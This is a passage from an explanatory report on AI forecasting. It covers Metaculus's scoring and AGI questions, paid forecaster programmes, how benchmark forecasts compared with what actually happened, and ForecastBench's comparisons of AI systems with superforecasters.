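where *p* is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, so someone who believes 80% expects 28 points from reporting it. She would expect only 21 from exaggerating to 90%.

The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the same question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

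Both scores are averages over the whole time a question is open. Suppose a question runs for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. A user who forecast 80% on all five days would average 68.

If a question resolves early, forecasters score zero for the rest of its scheduled time. Without this rule, they could exploit questions that only a "yes" can settle early, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. They would do best to start near 100% and lower their forecasts towards the end, whatever they believed.

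Some tournaments also pay cash. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided most prize pools in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Someone with twice a rival's total wins four times as much, which strongly encourages people to answer every question and to answer early. Metaculus considers the method to essentially reward honest forecasts if a tournament has enough independent questions. If it has few, squaring could reward gambling, because a large gain in score adds more prize money than an equal loss takes away. This is a particular concern for AI tournaments, where one new model can settle several questions at once. Metaculus can limit the problem by giving closely related questions less weight.

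### Clients and grants

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. It sells tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of paid "Pro Forecasters". Metaculus began offering forecasts directly to organisations and decision-makers in 2020, and says this attracted new funding and users. It is unclear how much of its income comes from clients.

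Open Philanthropy granted Metaculus about $11.9 million, mostly to develop the platform. Metaculus introduced the Peer score, the option to annul questions and its current prize formula in 2023 and 2024, when it was receiving the grants for the platform.

Metaculus also lets users link two yes-or-no questions as a "conditional pair". Users forecast the second question twice, once assuming the first resolves "yes" and once assuming it resolves "no". When the first question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption proved false and scores the other. This gives conditional forecasts the track record that FRI's scenario studies mostly lack, but only for events that resolve reasonably soon. Like the economists' forecasts, the pairs don't isolate cause and effect.

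Pro Forecasters are mostly users with excellent records who explain their reasoning well. They answer selected public or private questions for a particular client. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, received monthly reports on respiratory disease. Unlike on the open site, the client knows who is forecasting and can expect an answer to every question. The Pros whom Metaculus advertises include a former research fellow at Coefficient Giving and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a think tank on AI policy. Some of its best forecasters therefore come from the same circles as the people who fund and use AI forecasts.

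### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus's AI work grew partly out of the tournaments Open Philanthropy funded in 2019 and 2021, but its most widely quoted AI forecasts come from two long-running questions with no prize for the right date. The first was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Its current version, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), dates from January 2020. The second, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed that August.

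Each question sets four tests that a single system must pass. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell by conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. The wording used here for the harder question comes from Longterm Wiki and from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of that question.

| Test | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
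| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with difficult questions, in text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests understanding of ambiguous sentences | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a set of academic exams, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | At least 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each |
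| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent |

Metaculus probably revised the harder question after it opened, since the model car is a "circa-2021" kit. Early forecasts may therefore have been about a somewhat different event.

For the easier question, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers is enough, without tests by anyone outside the company. If people dispute the claim, the question's author (username Anthony) votes on it with two AI experts he has chosen. The date that counts is when the developers first described the system in public, even if the judges decide much later.

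A system could pass all four of the easier tests and still be unable to do most office jobs. A very capable system could also fail to qualify on a technicality. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, and a company has little reason to spend time on an old video game. Either error would make the resolution date a poor guide to when general AI arrived.

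The harder tests avoid some of these problems, but they also measure a few skills rather than usefulness across many kinds of work. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that its author would not consider the system that satisfies the Metaculus question to be AGI. Very few people had bet, and the outcome depends on the author's opinion.

Metaculus dropped "Artificial General Intelligence" from the first question's title, which makes the lower standard clearer. Yet *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus's account of its methods, describes one of the company's most-cited questions as being about when AGI will arrive. People who see the date in a news article may never see the four tests. Some forecasters may not have read the tests closely either, and may be answering a looser question about human-like AI.

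### How the dates moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early median forecasts for weakly general AI. The later figures come from Metaculus's question pages.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
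| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for weakly general AI fell less smoothly in the early years than the table suggests. It dropped to 2032 in August 2020, then climbed to 2047 by October 2021. The number of forecasters also grew, from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026. In 2022, about 60 people joined within a few days, raising the number of forecasters by a fifth just as the median was falling. A change in a Metaculus median can therefore reflect new forecasters as well as existing ones changing their minds, whereas LEAP can compare the same people's answers in two surveys.

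No one had resolved the question by the end of January 2026. That is weak evidence against the crowd's forecast, which gave roughly even odds of resolution by then. But a reader who took the 2023 headline as a prediction of human-like AI by 2026 would have been misled by both the date and the definition.

The median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026. The median for the harder question moved about three years later between early 2025 and October 2025, then eight months earlier by July 2026. That last move suggests that forecasters had not simply become more doubtful about AI progress over those nine months. Those on the weakly general AI question may have begun to doubt that anyone would run its tests.

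By autumn 2026, both medians had moved earlier again, by about a year for the easier question and two years for the harder one. The middle half of the crowd's probability still covered a wide range, from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general system. The first range begins at about the time of the reading, so users gave roughly a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already existed or was about to appear. That is reasonable because judges can recognise a system long after its release.

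On a third Metaculus question, the median forecast was that the first superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the crowd expects the first general AI system, which is presumably much less capable than a superintelligent one. Medians don't add up exactly, particularly if some people expect very long delays. Also, only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the general system, and those drawn to it may expect faster progress than most.

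The Metaculus date for a general system is also twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI. Much of that difference could come from LEAP's far more demanding definition. The Metaculus crowd may also be more optimistic about progress, but comparing medians for different events can't show how much more.

### What an open crowd can show

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI to change the world soon are probably more likely to forecast when AGI will arrive. Metaculus responds to concerns about bias by saying that individual errors tend to cancel out in a large group, provided the group is not biased in the same direction. A long series of outcomes would expose a shared bias in forecasts of elections or disease outbreaks, but no such series exists for AGI.

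A related complaint is that knowledgeable people can't make their forecasts count for more, whereas in a market, someone who is sure the price is wrong can bet heavily against it. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a reader who had strong reason to think that a cryptocurrency company would not collapse, but whose forecast carried no more weight than a stranger's guess. It also points out that giving each person one vote has an advantage, because a median largely ignores a few absurd answers, while a market price can be moved by someone with money who is confident in an absurd belief.

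Until November 2024, when it retired the feature, Metaculus published a second forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, this forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary Community Prediction. The tiny difference suggests that counting users almost equally loses little accuracy on the questions Metaculus can check, which are mostly short-run. The loss could be larger on specialised questions about AI, where a few experts might know much more than everyone else.

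Metaculus also cites its accuracy in general competitions. The Community Prediction outscored 99.5% of entrants in one annual contest for 2023 and 97.7% in the next. These results are good evidence that its method works on questions that resolve within a year, but weaker evidence that it works for forecast dates that users have been revising since 2020 with almost no feedback.

The scoring rule also gives forecasters little reason to work hard on AGI dates. The weakly general AI question is due to stay open until 1 January 2200, nearly 180 years after it began. If it resolves in September 2027, the first 7.6 years will count and the remaining 172 will score zero. Under the rule in the scores FAQ, even the best possible forecast, held from the first day, would average about 8 Baseline points instead of 183. Metaculus compares its users to Wikipedia editors, who contribute because they enjoy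 it and want to be useful, and it has to rely largely on those motives for AGI questions.

Far fewer people forecast the less famous questions. In autumn 2026, 35 people had forecast world economic growth five years after AGI, 28 had forecast the US employment rate and 14 had forecast deaths from infectious disease. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could change the median. But precise technical questions can attract more people if they resolve soon. A question on the best score AI would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, had drawn 755 forecasters.

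According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Metaculus and prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and their resolution criteria often frustrate users. Metaculus says it publishes fewer questions than it receives so that each can get enough attention. It also says it allows questions to be annulled because even well-written ones can fail to anticipate what happens. An AI forecaster could remove the need to limit the number of questions, because it doesn't have to wait for a crowd. Metaculus has released one, Autocast, which answers any question a user types in, according to Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. The Community Prediction currently excludes bots by default.

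Despite these weaknesses, an open platform leaves a public record that few experts or company leaders provide voluntarily. Anyone can read the wording of the AGI questions and the arguments in hundreds of comments, and see that the median date the crowd forecast in 2023 has passed. Metaculus also keeps pages that list public figures' predictions next to related community forecasts. Researchers can use the AGI forecasts to study how opinion responds to events, even if the dates turn out to be wrong.

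### INFER

INFER, one of the two platforms Open Philanthropy funded through ARLIS, dealt with low participation by paying a core group to forecast regularly, an idea it took from its predecessor, Foretell. *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021) describes a group of 50 who would train in probabilistic forecasting and be paid monthly. Most had done well on at least ten scored questions in the previous season.

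When INFER launched its own programme in early 2022, it chose most of the members for their accuracy and participation in Foretell's previous season, and paid them for the time they gave each month. INFER's *2023 Pro Forecaster selections begin in December* (2022) describes a plan to select up to 100 people for the next season and judge them on their research, comments and regular updates as well as their accuracy relative to the crowd. Policymakers could expect these forecasters to keep working on a dull but important question, which Metaculus can't promise unless it hires Pros.

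By the 2025 season, RAND, an American policy research organisation, had taken over INFER and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* asks members to spend eight to ten hours a month on the program, make or update forecasts at least every two weeks, and explain their reasons in writing. The program's stated aim is to improve the forecasting and analysis behind US policy decisions, which is much the same as the purpose of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant in 2021.

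RAND chooses most of its Pro Forecasters from its own site but reserves a few places for people ranked in the top 50 on other platforms, such as Metaculus and GJ Open, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*. This helps RAND find skilled people quickly. It also means that when forecasts on two platforms agree, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

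## How the forecasts compared with what happened

Many AI forecasts made since 2021 have now resolved. Most underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects outside those tests.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years. Steinhardt has said that Open Philanthropy funded the contest and guesses that it paid Hypermind directly. Open Philanthropy's March 2021 contract with Hypermind may have covered the cost, since it also included forecasts of benchmark scores.

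The first year's results come from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice academic exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

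The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that predicted progress was surprisingly fast.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model whose results came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the large miss would have appeared in the following year's results.

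Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from the forecasting team Samotsvety, made with software that had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

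A reader pointed out that such jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Few teams have tried a new benchmark when it first appears, so early scores may understate what existing methods can do. Forecasters could have used the early gains on other benchmarks as a base rate.

### The second year

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the next round in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with several others. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters, who had an extra month of information, got MATH about right, but the MMLU result was again far outside their forecast distribution.

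The XPT asked for predictions of benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not yet check its forecasts against results. He instead compared them with the Metaculus crowd's updated forecasts for 2024. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results above their 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. It gave chances of 15% and 30% that the scores would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentiles.

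Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites these results in recommending tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on longer-term questions. Such tournaments are a good idea, but the ranking is weak evidence because it depends on two benchmarks and, for the XPT groups, uses Metaculus's forecasts in place of the outcome.

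A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought AI researchers were even worse at forecasting AI progress than professional forecasters. He based that impression mainly on informal conversations, and he suspects that researchers do better when they have to write down a number and get a small reward for accuracy. Researchers who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

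He made his own forecast for MATH by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each could add. He found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data.

The results also depended on the rules, which counted MATH scores only if the model had no calculator. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code, nearly 15 points above the official record. Inside information was another problem. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it became public. People with inside knowledge of an AI company's next result may have agreed not to forecast it.

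### The XPT's first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
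|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised.

Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts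 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

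Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules were often accurate because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

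### What four AI questions can show about risk

FRI had hoped short-run accuracy would help show whose estimates of existential risk to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This does not rule out a real link, because with 38 questions, luck affects each person's score and makes any true correlation look weaker.

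The AI questions alone seem to favour the experts, who also gave higher estimates of AI risk. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress.

The four outcomes were far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly AI systems improved at written tests between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who underestimated that would probably have got all four wrong. If *n* questions all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 questions. The evidence would then favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1 instead of 65 to 1.

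The two groups disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, rather than how fast it would progress, so an expert could be right about the MMLU benchmark but wrong about extinction. The next batch of XPT questions, due to resolve in 2030, includes broader ones. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would hardly distinguish the groups.

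### Metaculus on AI questions

Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, who worked at Metaculus, scored the site's forecasts on resolved AI questions when it still published a second, performance-weighted forecast. They found 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about dates or quantities. They scored the date and quantity forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast of a quantity implies a probability that the outcome will fall below any given value, and this score is in effect the average Brier score of these implied forecasts.

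| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Dates and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Performance-weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A claim that Metaculus's record on AI was "near chance" relied on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. The response was that even good forecasters score poorly on uncertain questions. In a simulation of the larger set of 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

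That shows the forecasts were better than random guesses, but the baselines are much easier to beat than the XPT's trend rule. The baseline for yes-or-no questions assigns a 50% probability every time. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", for example, a person who answered 30% every time would score 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. The baseline for quantities treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely, which few people who had looked at past data would do.

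On questions about all subjects that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction scored 0.108, about half its score on AI. Mühlbacher and his colleagues suspect that the AI questions were harder, but the crowd may instead have known less about AI. The crowd was also overconfident on the questions about quantities where it scored worst. The AI questions covered funding, company strategy and legislation as well as technical progress, so the researchers acknowledge that a good overall score would not show that the crowd's AGI dates are reliable.

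### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The question is based on the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher even if later problem sets are harder.

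The experts were clearly too cautious, but the test is very small. A reader commented that it had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers and the experts' forecast of 14% means about two. When FRI asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 then solved two that no model had solved before. A model that can solve a third of such problems in general would usually score between 20% and 47% on a set of 15.

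Another forecast was nearly overtaken before the survey closed. In wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The median forecast for the end of 2026, at 80% success, was about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that pace the record would pass 3.4 hours in about a month. Panelists who answered in April had not seen the new result, so the median probably combines forecasts made with and without knowledge of it.

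People who follow AI closely made similar errors. A January 2026 blog post predicted that the longest tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate would grow from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, drew 421 people who were more likely than most to expect rapid change. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Sage, which runs AI Digest, had a small 2024 contract from Open Philanthropy that probably supported the survey.

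The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches the performance of human experts.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
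| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in the XPT, although they were made only a year ahead. Forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. It was close to a practical ceiling, since all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

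Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was too low: it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The XPT's results on risk were similar. Two people may agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether systems with high scores will do useful work, and a survey of this kind cannot show which of them is right.

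Some people did expect AI itself to advance faster than it has. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Lifland's 2021 forecast for MATH had been far too low. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 to 18 months. The percentages are rough, because Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and the February estimate was higher when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

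Company leaders also expected too much, but less than their reputation for hype might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that events the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. An error of a factor of three is not small, though it may matter less to a government than a forecast that places an event years too late. Todd also scored his own earlier predictions and considered them too slow.

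### Results outside the benchmarks

In biology, novices with access to language models did far worse in Active Site's laboratory trial than forecasters had expected, but the models themselves matched experts on the written virology test sooner than expected.

The AI Digest survey asked about a similar danger. Its median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. That rating is the company's judgement about what its model might enable, whereas the trial measured what novices achieved. Forecasters could therefore have underestimated the chance of a higher rating and overestimated the novices' results without contradicting themselves.

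Political and cultural effects seem harder to predict than technical ones. Nardo (2026) argues this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, using Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* as an example. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo argues that people predicted AI capabilities well by trusting steady trends on a graph, and that politics has few such trends. One scenario is weak evidence for a general rule, but the overestimate of public concern in the AI Digest survey is consistent with it.

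### Finding the best AI forecasters

Neither superforecasters nor domain experts were consistently more accurate in the scored results. Experts did better on the XPT's AI benchmarks, the groups tied over all its resolved questions, and superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial, though not by a statistically significant margin. Superforecasters may do worse when progress is unusually fast, because they built their records mostly by forecasting political events, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Expecting little change would help them when experts overestimate a new technology.

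FRI's chief executive has said he is underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. FRI is using LEAP to identify "top AI forecasters" and has promised to share the results, but it does not appear to have published a list by early October 2026. Selecting people by accuracy will be difficult while so many questions depend on the same trend. In a year of rapid progress, someone who gives high answers to everything will score well on many benchmarks. FRI could distinguish these people from skilled forecasters by checking whether they also did well on questions where AI did worse than expected, such as those about the laboratory trial.

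## AI systems as forecasters

Open Philanthropy funded human forecasting for years before it funded tests of AI forecasting, and those tests reuse much of what the earlier grants built. FRI's benchmark compares AI models with superforecasters and takes many of its questions from Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), all of which have received philanthropic money. Metaculus runs bot tournaments on its own site and compares the bots with its human Pro Forecasters.

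Forecasting is also useful for testing AI, because a model may have seen the answers to an exam during training but cannot have seen next month's inflation figure. Earlier studies used questions that had already resolved, about events after a model's training data ended. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that new models soon make such question sets obsolete, and that a model's knowledge cutoff is often uncertain. Open Philanthropy's grant for their benchmark should keep it running until at least mid-2027.

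### ForecastBench

FRI's software collects questions every night and releases a set, currently of 500, every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from Polymarket and the three platforms above. The other half are "dataset questions", which the software writes by filling in templates with figures such as interest rates, share prices and counts of protests. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. Dataset questions resolve between a week and ten years after the forecast.

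The human forecasts date from July 2024. Five hundred members of the public each spent about an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200. FRI also gave 39 superforecasters nine days to forecast. Each answered 20 questions alone. About halfway through, they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast.

Superforecasters easily beat the best model, which was about as accurate as the public. Models did particularly badly on questions about two events together, such as a stock market record and a recession. On a set that included these questions, GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076. The superforecasters' score probably understates their accuracy, because they forecast each event separately and Karger and colleagues multiplied the probabilities as if the events were unrelated.

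FRI has not surveyed superforecasters again since 2024, and newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, FRI introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's raw score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error. If the market probability was 30% and the event happened, a forecaster who predicted 40% scores 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, which is better than the market. If the market probability was 95% and the event happened, a forecaster who predicted 90% scores 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075, which is slightly worse than the market. Dataset questions have no market, so FRI estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together, using the overlap between the questions that different models answered. It then rescales the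 results to read like ordinary Brier scores.

### From GPT-4 to parity

The scores below use three different scales, so they are comparable only within each measure. Lower is better throughout.

| Measure | Forecaster | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 2024 | Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 to 0.116 |
| | Public | 0.121 | 0.101 to 0.141 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.099 to 0.146 |
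| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score, October 2025 | Superforecasters | 0.081 | – |
| | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | – |
| | GPT-4 | 0.131 | – |
| Difference from the market's Brier score, August 2026 | Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| | Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

The 2025 figures come from *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

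In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values but no scores. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

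None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so FRI calls the systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equal. A p-value of 0.14 puts DeepMind's system about 1.1 standard errors behind, and the data fit a gap twice as large as the one observed about as well as they fit no gap. To show equality, FRI would have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the difference lies within it. "Likely reached parity" seems fair for Cassi but generous for the others.

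Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. FRI considers these a better test of judgement than dataset questions, on which models can gain an advantage by quickly looking up figures and calculating base rates. But the gap between the two scores in the table is less than 0.005, the interval around each score is more than 0.03 wide, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

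A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that the institute had compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. An AI system that matches the superforecasters' median may therefore beat most individual superforecasters.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but some of its criticisms are strong. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in 2024. FRI had listed the same problem among its caveats. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. This is only partly right, since they could confer for about half of the nine days. However, they did not keep updating their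 forecasts as they would for a client.

It also criticizes the questions. One "market" question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which tests little of what a government would want from a forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a rival AI system, similarly criticizes questions on chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in Metaculus's tournaments.

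The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices FRI shows them, which are usually from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that FRI's July post did not mention this or examine whether the new leaders were doing the same.

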